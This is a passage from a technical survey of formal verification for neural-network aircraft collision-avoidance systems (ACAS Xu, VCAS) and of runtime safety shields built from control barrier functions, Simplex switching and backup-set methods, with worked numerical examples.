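| Network turns as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s | 309 ft |
| Network turns back into the intruder's path | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship, aircraft converging vertically | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s | 499 ft |
| Slower intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 159 s | Under 500 ft |

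Bak and Tran attribute the encounter at 140 ft/s to the ownship's low speed and suggest increasing the system's range so the ownship can turn earlier. The direction of the turn matters at least as much. The intruder crosses from left to right, and the network turns the ownship the same way, to the right. In the same model, a weak left turn starting at the same moment would have kept the aircraft about 2,700 ft apart.

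The encounter at 114 ft/s is more worrying because the network causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind, and the two aircraft would have passed about 4,300 ft apart if neither had turned. The network turns the ownship right for most of a minute, back into the intruder's path. The average risk ratio could be good despite this error.

In the encounter with the slower intruder, the network switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and its bearing changes from −180° to 180°, which is the same direction but the opposite end of the network's input range. This is the only one of the four encounters in which both aircraft stay within the 600 kn (1,013 ft/s) limit of the ACAS Xu standard; the other three intruders exceed it.

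All four collisions happen with perfect sensors, an ownship that turns at exactly the advised rate without delay, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The collisions therefore cannot be blamed on a slow pilot or an erratic intruder, which makes the counterexamples more convincing. A safety proof that relies on the same assumptions would be less convincing because it would not cover such pilots or intruders. The results concern prototype networks, so they do not show that the ACAS Xu table or later versions of the system have the same faults.

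### The speed range that could be proved safe

Many of the unsafe encounters involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With finer rounding, their search checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the quantised system safe against every intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s. The proof failed when they lowered the ownship's speed range to between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and they then found the collision at 964 ft/s in the original system.

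The safe speed range of 592 to 711 kn is hardly useful in practice because it overlaps the ACAS Xu standard's range by only 8 kn. A strong turn at 1,000 ft/s also requires about 58° of bank and a load factor of 1.9 g, and in the model the aircraft can begin this turn instantly.

The proof also checks for an NMAC only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 ft/s can cross the 1,000 ft width of the NMAC zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states. The one-second interval matters much less for the HCAS proof, because the aircraft close at no more than 385 ft/s and the proved separation is more than twice the NMAC distance.

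At the HCAS speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s, the backward search also proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe with rounded inputs. It took 60.6 seconds, or about two processor-hours if all 128 processors were busy, compared with 227 processor-hours for HCAS. These times are not fully comparable, because the HCAS proof covers the network's actual output at every point in each cell. The safety result for the ACAS Xu networks clearly depends on speed, since without rounding they cause a collision at 114 and 1,100 ft/s.

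Random simulation would probably have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 NMACs per batch. In another 100 batches with the aircraft converging vertically, they found about one NMAC per 21 million encounters. The fastest ownship in any simulated NMAC was flying at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found unsafe encounters at 882 and 964 ft/s.

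### Ten encounters with fixed speeds

In 2023, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues published ten closed-loop tests for the five ACAS Xu networks that handle aircraft at the same altitude. Each test fixes the speeds and headings of both aircraft. The ownship may start up to 5,000 ft to either side of its nominal position and up to 200 ft ahead of or behind it.

| Test | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Starting range (ft) |
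|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder abeam on the left | 955 | 1,050 | 43,736 |
| Intruder chasing from behind | 463 | 900 | 43,736 |
| Intruder gaining from the right | 100 | 200 | 43,736 |
| Intruder gaining from the left | 205 | 600 | 43,736 |
| Intruder closing from the left | 362 | 300 | 43,736 |
| Intruder abeam on the right | 609 | 750 | 43,736 |
| Equal speeds, intruder on the right | 1,146 | 1,145 | 87,472 |
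| Intruder closing from the right | 636 | 450 | 43,736 |
| Ownship chasing from behind | 497 | 60 | 43,736 |
| Head-on | 600 | 600 | 120,000 |

The researchers checked the tests with NNV and nnenum, two tools that follow sets of states forward in time. When a set of states could receive more than one advisory, the tools had to follow each one. Combining every advisory with every set of positions could produce as many as 781,250 sets after ten steps. By recording which advisory belonged to which set, the researchers cut this to 512.

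Both tools proved that the ownship stayed safe in all ten tests. This is consistent with Bak and Tran's counterexamples because the tests cover only a few combinations of speed. The intruder is never more than three times as fast as the ownship in the tests, but it is eight to ten times as fast in the two worst collisions. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say the tests were not meant to cover every state. Nine of the ten tests also involve aircraft flying in roughly the same direction, because rules on cruising altitude normally separate opposing traffic.

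On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per test and NNV took 140,819 seconds, or about 39 hours. That is a factor of about 820, although the researchers describe it as four orders of magnitude. NNV divides the starting set in advance and uses the full nonlinear equations of motion. nnenum divides sets only when necessary and replaces some of the equations with a linear approximation fitted to simulations. Anyone relying on nnenum's proofs for approval would have to show that the approximation error is small enough.

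In two of the tests, the tools also predicted different flight paths. Small numerical differences led to different advisories at one step, and in the test with the intruder chasing from behind, the resulting positions differed by as much as 1,100 ft. Both of those paths were safe, but rounding in an aircraft's own computer could produce a third path.

### Proving safe regions for unlimited time

Reachability tools calculate with particular numbers, so a new speed or acceleration usually means a new computation. A theorem prover works with symbols, so one proof can cover every value that meets the stated conditions. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the developers of ACAS X to apply this approach to the vertical system for crewed aircraft in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They gave a fuller account in *A Formally Verified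 Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016).

For each advisory, they defined a safe region, meaning the set of states from which following the advisory prevents an NMAC. They began with the weakest response that the advisory allows. Suppose the ownship has vertical rate v and receives an advisory to climb at a rate of at least u. If the pilot responds immediately with acceleration a, the height gained after t seconds is

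vt + at²/2 until the aircraft reaches the rate u

ut − (u − v)²/(2a) after that

A pilot who responds more strongly will fly above this minimum path, so the intruder is safe if it is more than 100 ft below the path whenever it is within 500 ft horizontally.

For example, suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and closing at 400 ft/s. The ownship receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, and the pilot accelerates at g/4. Gaining 100 ft takes about 5.5 seconds, so the intruder must be at least 2,700 ft away when the advisory arrives.

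The researchers also modelled a pilot who may accelerate in the wrong direction at up to g/3 for the five seconds before responding. In the worst case, the ownship would be descending at more than 3,200 ft/min when the pilot started to follow the advisory. Getting 100 ft above the intruder would take about 30 seconds in total, and the required distance would grow to about 12,400 ft. The assumed pilot response therefore changes the safe region far more than a small change in climb rate would.

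The proof that the regions are safe uses an invariant, a condition that remains true as the system runs. If the state is in the safe region for the current advisory, following that advisory keeps it there. The system may switch to another advisory only if the state is also in that advisory's safe region. No state in a safe region is an NMAC, so none can occur, however long the encounter lasts or often the advisory changes. Jeannin and colleagues checked this argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.

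The ACAS X table is too large to verify directly. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) estimates that doing so would involve at least half a trillion cases. Jeannin and colleagues instead compared the table's advisory at its grid points with the advisories that the safe regions allow. They found parts of the table that are provably safe and others where following the advisory could lead to an NMAC, and reported both to the developers. *Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Dynamics* (2017) came from a related effort by a group that had been the independent verification team for ACAS X since 2013.

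An advisory outside its safe region does not always lead to a collision, because ACAS X might strengthen or reverse it in time. The basic theorem requires each advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, so the 2016 work added regions for advisories that a later advisory can correct.

A more serious limitation is that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and the intruder keeps a constant vertical rate. Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed such restrictions by treating the encounter as a game in which each aircraft makes its own decisions. Their proofs cover more realistic intruders but, like the earlier ones, concern safe regions rather than a neural network.

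### Checking a network against a safe region

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) connected the two lines of work in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. The theorem already covers the aircraft's motion, so they only had to show that the network chooses an advisory the safe region allows in every state covered by the invariant. This checks the network's answers individually, but passing the check guarantees safety for unlimited time because the condition comes from the theorem.

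The safe regions have curved boundaries, but network verifiers normally accept only straight ones. A method called Mosaic encloses each curve between straight lines and gives the simplified problem to an existing verifier. When the verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic tests it against the original curve to remove false alarms created by the straight lines. Mosaic also groups the conditions so that the verifier does not examine the same inputs repeatedly. For VCAS, this reduced a possible 39 trillion queries to about 19,000.

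Teuber and colleagues checked eight VCAS networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict", against an intruder in level flight. They covered relative heights up to 8,000 ft, ownship vertical rates up to 100 ft/s (6,000 ft/min) and times to loss of horizontal separation of 6 to 40 seconds.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions containing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
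| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthened descent, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthened climb, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthened descent, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthened climb, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

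In one unsafe encounter, the network switches from advising a climb to advising a descent, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. The two safe results do not cover any new "clear of conflict" advisory, and the researchers found counterexamples for those two networks as well when they let the intruder climb or descend.

These results need not conflict with the 2019 VCAS proof, because the two studies examined different systems. Julian and Kochenderfer's networks had five layers of 25 units, while the ones here have six layers of 45. The 2019 analysis also followed encounters from the beginning, so it ignored states that the network's advisories would prevent. Teuber and colleagues used a stricter condition that covers every state from which the theorem guarantees an escape, including some that might never occur after the network's own earlier advisories. Their check also uses the version of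 the theorem in which every advisory has to be safe forever, so some of the counterexample regions may contain encounters in which a later advisory would prevent a collision.

A reachability proof can succeed even if the network behaves badly in states the aircraft never reaches, but it has to model every step of the encounter. A check against a safe region gives a guarantee with no time limit and a complete list of the states where the network breaks the rule. Engineers can use that list to retrain the network or to decide where a backup controller should take over.

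### Work published in 2026

Recent work has improved the components of these proofs more than it has widened the range of speeds and manoeuvres they cover. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still tests ACAS Xu with the original ten open-loop properties. A tool can therefore do well on the best-known collision-avoidance benchmark without analysing how the aircraft moves.

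*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to calculate tighter bounds on a network's outputs. On the inputs of ACAS Xu property 1, the bounds were narrower on average than those from NNV and two other tools. The researchers also used their method to prove properties 1, 3 and 4 for every network these properties apply to. These are open-loop results, but tighter bounds could also reduce false alarms in a closed-loop check. In that check, a loose bound at one second enlarges the set of states at every later second.

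In theorem proving, *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) returns to the ACAS X safe regions, each of which has two equivalent descriptions. One refers to every future moment and is convenient for proving safety, while the other gives the boundary directly and is convenient for checking a table or a network. The paper shows how to transfer the safety theorem from the first description to the second through a proved refinement, without repeating the whole proof. This makes it easier to keep a proof valid when engineers rewrite a model, but the theorem still assumes the intruder flies straight.

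## Building a shield that works with limited control

Engineers finish the proofs described so far before takeoff. In flight, a shield must make a related check many times a second, to determine whether the aircraft could still recover with the control it has if the learned controller's next command went through. An altitude floor is the simplest case. Let H be the aircraft's altitude and H_min the floor. The aircraft obeys the rule as long as H − H_min is positive, but a shield that waits until this difference reaches zero will act too late, because an aircraft cannot stop descending at once.

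### The height needed to stop a descent

Suppose the aircraft is descending at w feet per second with its wings level, and its load factor may not exceed n. At that limit the lift is n times the weight, so the net upward acceleration is (n − 1)g. The descent stops after w/((n − 1)g) seconds, at an average rate of w/2, so the aircraft loses a height of

w²/(2(n − 1)g)

| Descent rate | Load factor limit | Time to level off | Height lost |
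|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ft/s (6,000 ft/min) | 2 g | 3.1 s | 155 ft |
| 100 ft/s (6,000 ft/min) | 1.25 g | 12.4 s | 620 ft |
| 167 ft/s (10,000 ft/min) | 2 g | 5.2 s | 430 ft |

The height needed to recover from a descent grows with the square of the descent rate, and lowering the pull-up limit from 2 g to 1.25 g quadruples it. An aircraft flying 12% above its stall speed can pull only 1.25 g, so a shield designed for 2 g would start the recovery far too late.

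Several details increase the height further. If the load factor builds up gradually, with a time constant of half a second, the loss from 100 ft/s at 2 g rises from 155 ft to about 200 ft. Bank has a larger effect, because at 60° a 2 g pull produces just enough vertical lift to carry the weight and cannot slow the descent. If the aircraft rolls level from that bank angle at 10° per second while holding 2 g, it loses about 330 ft. The formula also treats lift as pointing straight up, which is nearly true in a shallow descent. In the wings-level model that Singletary and colleagues use, an aircraft in a 30° dive at 400 ft/s with a 4 g limit loses about 217 ft, while the formula gives 207 ft.

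The formula defines a control-invariant set for the floor. A descending aircraft is in the set if

H − H_min ≥ w²/(2(n − 1)g)

and a level or climbing one is in the set if it is above the floor. During a full pull-up, the height above the floor shrinks at the rate w. The height still needed to stop shrinks at exactly the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant until the aircraft is level. It can then remain level for ever.

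The set depends on the control limit. An aircraft 400 ft above the floor and descending at 100 ft/s is inside the set for a 2 g limit but outside the set for a 1.25 g limit. Singletary and colleagues also distinguish forward invariance, which means that a given controller keeps the aircraft inside the set, from control invariance, which means that at least one such controller exists. The altitude set is control invariant because the pull-up keeps the aircraft inside it, but a learned controller that keeps diving would still take the aircraft out of it.

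### Barrier functions and the commands they require

A barrier function turns a safe set into a rule about commands. It gives each state x a number h(x) that is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The command u must then satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often γh for some positive constant γ. The condition allows h to fall, but the maximum rate of fall shrinks as h does, reaching zero on the boundary. With α(h) = γh, h never drops below h(0)·e^(−γt), so an aircraft that starts inside the set stays there. Researchers call h a control barrier function if every state in the set has some command that satisfies the condition.

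Whether such a command exists depends on the control limits. Let y be the height above the floor. Using h = y fails at once, because ḣ = −w whatever the load factor is. The command changes the acceleration and affects the descent rate only later. A common remedy is to include the descent rate:

h = y − w/γ

This barrier keeps the descent rate below γ times the height. On its boundary, the barrier value h stops falling only if the aircraft accelerates upwards at γw or more. The table applies this condition with γ = 0.5 per second and a 2 g limit.

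| Descent rate | Height on the boundary | Load factor required | Height lost in a 2 g pull-up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ft/s | 100 ft | 1.78 g | 39 ft | The condition holds |
| 100 ft/s | 200 ft | 2.55 g | 155 ft | The condition fails, but the aircraft can recover |
| 167 ft/s | 334 ft | 3.60 g | 433 ft | The aircraft goes through the floor |

In the last row, h is not yet negative when the required command exceeds the aircraft's limits. Even with an immediate 2 g pull-up, the aircraft crosses the floor while still descending at about 80 ft/s. The middle row is less serious because a 2 g pull-up would keep the aircraft above the floor, but the barrier can no longer be used to prove this.

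A smaller γ prevents the failure. It must be no larger than (n − 1)g/w, with w set to the fastest descent rate allowed, which gives about 0.19 per second at 167 ft/s. The proof therefore requires a limit on descent speed. At 167 ft/s, the barrier keeps the aircraft about 867 ft above the floor, exactly twice the height a full pull-up needs.

It is better to build the control limit into the barrier from the start:

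h = y − w²/(2(n − 1)g)

With this choice, a full pull-up gives ḣ = 0, which always satisfies the condition, so at least one command is always permitted. However, few problems have a stopping distance that can be written as a one-line formula. The designs below differ mainly in how they find the safe set and what they do near its boundary.

### Switching to a backup

The oldest of these designs is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module hands control to a simpler backup controller when necessary. Llanes, Abate and Coogan note in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* that the hard part is building a decision module that does not switch too late.

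For example, an aircraft is descending at 100 ft/s and is 50 ft inside the boundary of its 2 g set, or about 205 ft above the floor. The monitor runs ten times a second, and a faulty controller pushes the nose down at 0 g. After two steps the aircraft is still 9 ft inside the boundary. A monitor that checks only the present state allows a third command, which puts the aircraft 13 ft outside the boundary. The backup then pulls 2 g, and the aircraft bottoms out 13 ft below the floor. To prevent this, the monitor has to predict where the worst possible command could take the aircraft before the next check.

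To prove that a switching shield is safe, engineers must show that the backup keeps the aircraft safe starting from any state in which the monitor might switch, and that no command the learned controller could send would take the aircraft outside those states within one step. The monitor needs little computation if engineers have a formula for this set of states, since it evaluates the formula once per step.

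Switching is abrupt and can repeat. If the monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is back inside the boundary, a controller that keeps pushing the aircraft down will trigger the backup again moments later. Requiring a larger margin before control returns stops the rapid alternation but keeps the aircraft from its task for longer. Singletary and colleagues cite this disruption as a reason to look for gentler designs.

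### Making the smallest change

A second kind of shield keeps as much of the learned controller's command as the barrier condition allows. At each step it solves an optimisation problem to find the command u closest to the requested command u_d, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)). If the requested command already satisfies the condition, it goes through unchanged.

Without control limits, the problem has an exact solution that needs no search. Molnar and colleagues use it for several controls at once, and for a single control it reduces to

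u = u_d + max(0, −a)/b

where a = ḣ(x, u_d) + α(h(x)) is the slack left by the requested command, and b is the change in ḣ for each unit of command. Take the same aircraft, 50 ft inside its boundary and descending at 100 ft/s, with γ = 1 per second. For a load factor N, the 2 g barrier gives ḣ = 100(N − 2). A request for 1 g makes h fall at 100 ft/s, but the condition allows only 50 ft/s. The slack is therefore −50, b is 100, and the shield raises the command to 1.5 g.

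The value of γ determines how early the shield acts. In this descent, the shield starts to require more than 1 g at 100 ft inside the boundary if γ = 1, and at 1,000 ft if γ = 0.1.

Adding control limits turns the formula into a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that small computers can solve quickly. Engineers must prove that the program always has a solution, and many designs fail this requirement. If no command satisfies both the barrier condition and the limits, the solver returns no command, and the software has to relax either the safety condition or the limits. Several constraints may have no common solution even when each can be satisfied alone.

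### Predicting the recovery in flight

The backup-set method replaces the stopping-distance formula with a simulation. Engineers provide a constraint function h, such as height above the floor, a backup controller that respects the control limits, and a small backup set in which that controller can keep the aircraft safe for ever. Several times a second, the shield simulates the backup manoeuvre from the present state over the next T seconds and computes

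h_I(x) = the smaller of: h_b at the end of the simulation, and the lowest value of h along the way

The function h_b is positive inside the backup set. If h_I is zero or more, the simulated aircraft breaks no constraint during the manoeuvre and ends in the backup set. For the floor, the manoeuvre might be a wings-level 2 g pull-up followed by level flight, and the backup set is level flight at or above the floor.

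Singletary and colleagues state the theorem behind this method. If the backup set lies within the constraints, the backup controller keeps the aircraft in that set once it is there, and the functions involved are continuous, then the set of all states with h_I ≥ 0 is control invariant, and the backup controller keeps the aircraft in it. A state belongs to this larger set if the backup controller can bring the aircraft from there to the backup set within T seconds without violating the constraints. Every later state in that recovery also belongs, because the rest of the recovery still meets these conditions. Once the aircraft reaches the backup set, it can stay there.

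The simulation already includes the control limits, so they need no separate treatment. The method expands a small, easily checked set, such as level flight, into a much larger one without requiring a formula for the larger set's boundary. If T is too short, the method is conservative. For example, stopping a 100 ft/s descent at 1.25 g takes 12.4 seconds, so with T = 10 seconds the simulation ends before the aircraft is level, and the shield treats a recoverable state as unsafe.

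An aeroplane cannot use the backup that suits a quadrotor, which is to stop and hover. For a geofence (a boundary the aircraft must not cross), Singletary and colleagues use a level 180° turn at a chosen bank angle φ*. They give an example of a controller that could fly it:

```
target bank = the smaller of φ* and a multiple of the heading still to turn
roll rate   = a multiple of (target bank - bank), clamped to its limits
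load factor = (1 + altitude correction - pitch correction) / cos(bank),
              clamped to its limits
```

The simulation runs the same clamped commands, so it shows whether the limits leave enough control for the whole manoeuvre. A level turn at 75° of bank needs 3.9 g, so a 4 g limit leaves only about 0.1 g to correct a loss of height.

The choice of backup set also depends on the shape of the fence. In the example, the set consists of the states in which the turn is complete. These states remain safe indefinitely beside a single straight fence, because the aircraft is flying away from it. Inside a closed area, the aircraft would eventually reach the opposite side, so the backup would have to end in something like a continuous circle.

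The amount of computation depends on how the shield uses h_I. Checking its sign takes one simulation per step. Finding the smallest change to the command also requires the slope of h_I, meaning how the end of the recovery would shift with each variable in the current state. For the eight-variable aircraft model that Singletary and colleagues use, the simulation must then track 64 more quantities.

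Llanes and colleagues show that a small computer can do this for a model of similar size. They used an eight-variable model of two quadrotors, each moving in a vertical plane, with unknown disturbances. One simulation of a system twice as large gives the lower and upper corners of a box that contains every state the disturbances could produce. To save time, they searched only near the previous answer for the best moment to reach the backup set. On a single-board computer, computing the box took less than five milliseconds and the optimisation less than one, fast enough for 100 commands a second.

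They also explain that the optimisation always has a solution when the model is exact, because the backup command is within the limits and preserves the recovery. In the version with disturbances, their program sends the backup command whenever the solver finds no solution.

Designers still have to prove that the backup set is safe and that the model describes the aircraft. Singletary and colleagues model the aircraft as a point with no angle of attack or sideslip. Their model leaves out wind and has no equation for changes in speed. A real aircraft may slow down in a hard turn, which would make the prediction wrong.

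### Blending the two commands

Singletary and colleagues avoid the slope calculation by mixing the requested command with the backup:

u = (1 − λ)·u_d + λ·u_b

λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I))

Far inside the safe set, λ is close to 0 and the requested command goes through almost unchanged, while on the boundary λ is 1 and the backup command replaces it entirely. The second theorem shows that this blend keeps the aircraft in the safe set under the same assumptions as the first, provided the requested command also varies smoothly enough with the state. This works because the aircraft can leave the safe set only through the boundary, where it flies the backup manoeuvre.

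At each step, the shield runs one simulation and does one multiplication for each control. It doesn't need slopes or a solver. It also doesn't need a smooth formula for combining rules, so with a floor, a ceiling and a geofence, h can be the smallest of the three margins.

The table compares the load factors the designs would command in the same 100 ft/s descent with a 2 g limit. It uses γ = 1 per second for the smallest change, β = 0.02 per foot for the blend, and the distance inside the 2 g boundary for h_I.

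| Distance inside the boundary | Requested | Switching | Smallest change | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ft | 1 g | 1 g | 1 g | 1.02 g |
| 50 ft | 0 g | 0 g | 1.5 g | 0.74 g |
| 50 ft | 1 g | 1 g | 1.5 g | 1.37 g |
| 50 ft | 1.6 g | 1.6 g | 1.6 g | 1.75 g |
| 0 ft | 1 g | 2 g | 2 g | 2 g |

Blending changes commands that were already safe, such as the 1.6 g request. It also corrects a dangerous command less than making the smallest safe change would. With a request for 0 g at 50 ft, the blended command still lets the aircraft descend faster, and the shield relies on λ rising quickly enough over the next second.

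In the theorem λ changes continuously, but on board it changes only once per computing step, so a fast aircraft could cross the boundary before the next update. A pilot or controller that keeps pushing against the limit can also cause an oscillation. The backup pulls the aircraft away from the limit, λ falls, the pilot's or controller's commands take effect again, and λ rises. Singletary and colleagues saw mild bouncing of this kind in flight. They could have reduced it with a steeper λ but preferred to leave the pilot more control.

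The theorem assumes that the backup command does not jump, but the rule for choosing the turn direction may break that condition. The backup turns left or right, whichever is shorter. When the aircraft flies squarely at a fence, the two turns are equally long, so a tiny change in heading can reverse the choice and make the command jump. Blending a left roll with a right roll near that heading could also produce almost no roll. The software could avoid the problem by keeping the first direction it chooses, but engineers would have to include the stored direction in the proof.

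### Barriers for aircraft that cannot stop

Collision avoidance between aeroplanes makes the control limits harder to handle because both aircraft must keep moving. Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues, in *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, begin with the obvious barrier, h = d² − D², where d is the distance between two aircraft and D the smallest distance allowed. Suppose the aircraft are at the same altitude, exactly D apart and head-on. Then h = 0, and the condition requires that h stop falling. But neither aircraft can fly slower than v_min, so

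ḣ ≤ −4·D·v_min

No turn or climb can change this rate at that instant. The state counts as safe, and a collision may already be unavoidable.

They solve this by choosing an evasive manoeuvre, predicting it over all future time, and defining h as the smallest margin the two aircraft would ever have. The manoeuvre always satisfies the barrier condition because, as time passes, the prediction covers only the remaining part of the same future, and the minimum over that part cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole. Because the prediction has no time limit, the method needs no backup set, but engineers have to find a manoeuvre whose entire future they can calculate.

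One such manoeuvre is for both aircraft to circle in the same direction at the same turn rate. The square of their distance then rises and falls as a cosine wave, so the minimum has an exact formula. In their simulations, the aircraft fly at 15 to 25 m/s, turn at up to 13° per second and must stay 5 m apart. The manoeuvre uses 16 m/s and 11.7° per second, or 90% of the turning limit, because the proof needs some control in reserve to correct a small excursion outside the set. The turn radius is about 78 m. Two aircraft flying head-on must begin the manoeuvre at least

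√(4 × 78 × 5 + 5²) ≈ 40 m

apart. That is eight times the distance that the simple barrier would accept.

In the model, each aircraft can change its turn rate instantly. At 16 m/s, this turn needs about 18° of bank. An aircraft that rolls at 30° per second takes 0.6 seconds to reach that angle, and the pair would close another 20 m in that time. For a real aircraft, the boundary would therefore have to be up to 50% farther out, or the barrier would have to include bank angle.

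The choice of manoeuvre determines the size of the safe set. Squires and colleagues also tried a manoeuvre in which both aircraft fly straight. Under that barrier, two aircraft on an exact collision course are unsafe at any distance, so the researchers had to start them 2° off course. The manoeuvre is used only to calculate h, and the shield does not have to fly it. The optimisation still picks the smallest change to the requested command, which can include a climb or descent when the aircraft start at slightly different altitudes, even though both manoeuvres are level.

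With three aircraft, barriers that work for each pair can conflict. In the researchers' example, the barrier for aircraft 1 and 2 is calculated as if every aircraft turns right, and the barrier for aircraft 1 and 3 as if every aircraft turns left. At one moment, the first barrier requires aircraft 1 to turn right at its limit, while the second requires it to turn left at its limit. Calculating every barrier from the same manoeuvre solves this, because that manoeuvre then satisfies all of them at once. This also works for a group of 20 aircraft, which has 190 pairs.

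The optimisation would normally need every aircraft's requested command. Squires and colleagues avoid this by dividing the slack in the barrier condition between the two aircraft. Each aircraft assumes that the other will fly the shared manoeuvre, calculates how much slack that would leave, and uses at most half of it. Together they then satisfy the condition without exchanging commands.

The two aircraft still have to know each other's positions and headings and run the same shield, which suits a fleet under one operator. An ordinary intruder hasn't agreed to run it, so the shield has to allow for the intruder's worst manoeuvre, which makes the safe set smaller.

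### Putting bank and turning into the barrier

Molnar and colleagues found that their first shield could not make an aeroplane turn, and the structure of the equations explains why. Roll rate changes bank, bank changes the direction of flight, and direction changes position. Their first barrier was

h_e = distance to the boundary − (10 seconds × closing speed)

Forward acceleration and pitch rate affect the closing speed directly. Roll rate affects it only through the bank angle, which does not appear in h_e, so nothing in the optimisation favoured rolling the aircraft.

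They corrected this with backstepping, a method that adds the missing stage to the barrier. It first calculates a safe turning rate R_s from h_e and then subtracts a penalty if the aircraft's actual turning rate R is different:

h = h_e − (R_s − R)²/(2μ)

The turning rate depends on the bank angle, so roll rate now changes h and the optimisation can use it. With the value of μ used in the simulations, a difference of 3° per second between the actual and the safe turning rate reduces the margin by about 14 m. Since h is never larger than h_e, keeping the new barrier h positive also keeps the old barrier h_e positive.

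In the simulated test, the aircraft had to avoid another aircraft and then two connected fences. It sped up, pitched up and turned left to miss the other aircraft, then turned right and flew along the fence. Its original course met the fences at angles of only 14° and 27°. If it had flown squarely at a single fence, the required acceleration would have pointed straight backwards and R_s would have been zero, so this barrier would also have started by slowing the aircraft. A backup-set shield does not have this weakness, because its prediction covers the whole turn instead of just the next instant.

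The shield combines the three rules using a smooth approximation of the smallest margin. The approximation never exceeds the true minimum, which is safe, but with three rules and the researchers' settings it can be up to 157 m too low. The researchers note that the combined rule is not guaranteed to be a valid barrier, because the three rules may require contradictory commands. Finding general conditions that prevent such conflicts remains an open problem.

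Engineers must also decide how to weigh changes to different controls against each other. Molnar and colleagues chose weights that make changing the acceleration by 6 m/s², the roll rate by 34° per second or the pitch rate by 6° per second equally intrusive. Other weights would produce a different manoeuvre from the same barrier.

A second version leaves the aircraft's equations out of the barrier. It calculates a safe velocity and passes it to the existing flight controller, which tracks it. The proof requires the controller's tracking error to shrink faster than the barrier lets the aircraft approach the boundary. This version is simpler, but it produced larger control inputs in the same test.

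The researchers also ran the backstepping shield on a detailed simulation of the X-62, a modified F-16, with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning as the main controller. The shield steered the aircraft clear of another aircraft. The researchers had tuned the shield to stay within the aircraft's limits on angle of attack, load factor, roll rate and control-surface movement, because the simulator would have stopped if the aircraft had exceeded them. The result is encouraging for a shield based on a simple model, but it comes from a single encounter, and there is no proof that the same tuning will respect the limits in other encounters.

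### Learning the barrier

Simulating a recovery at every step may be too slow for a detailed model or a small computer, so engineers can run the simulations in advance. They simulate the backup manoeuvre with its real limits from many starting states, record the smallest margin reached from each, and train a neural network to predict that margin from the state. Squires and colleagues use the same margin as a barrier, so a network that reproduced it perfectly would respect the control limits.

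A trained network only approximates the true margin, and errors in both its value and its slope matter. If the network overestimates the margin by 50 ft, the shield may let the aircraft sink 50 ft below the floor. The slope can be wrong even when the values are close. Suppose the true margin increases by one foot for every foot of height, and the network's prediction ripples 5 ft above and below it every 20 ft of height. The prediction is never off by more than 5 ft, yet at some heights it rises as the aircraft descends. An optimisation that relied on the slope there would push the aircraft down.

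A learned barrier therefore needs its own verification. Engineers must prove that every state the network marks as safe obeys the constraints, and that each of those states has a command within the limits that satisfies the barrier condition. They can use the bounding and splitting methods developed for collision-avoidance networks, but they have to bound the network's slope as well as its output, and include the aircraft's equations. More inputs also mean more boxes to check. Cutting each variable of an eight-variable aircraft model into ten pieces gives 100 million boxes, a thousand times as many as for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs.

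A safety guarantee can weaken between the theory and the software, as a recent paper shows. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) measures danger in time instead of distance. Its barrier is the shortest time in which another aircraft could reach this one if it tried to, minus a chosen safety time. The calculation assumes that the threatened aircraft keeps flying straight. Computing that time exactly means solving a difficult optimisation problem for every pair of aircraft, so the paper simplifies the problem twice.

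The researchers first assume that the other aircraft follows one particular pursuit law, so the barrier covers only that pursuer. They then train a network to predict the pursuit time. The network overestimates the time in some cases and underestimates it in others, and the researchers state that the guarantee "does not transfer" to the barrier they actually use. They suggest training the network never to overestimate, which would restore the guarantee against the assumed pursuer. But training can only encourage this at the examples it uses, so someone would still have to prove that the network never overestimates in the states between them.

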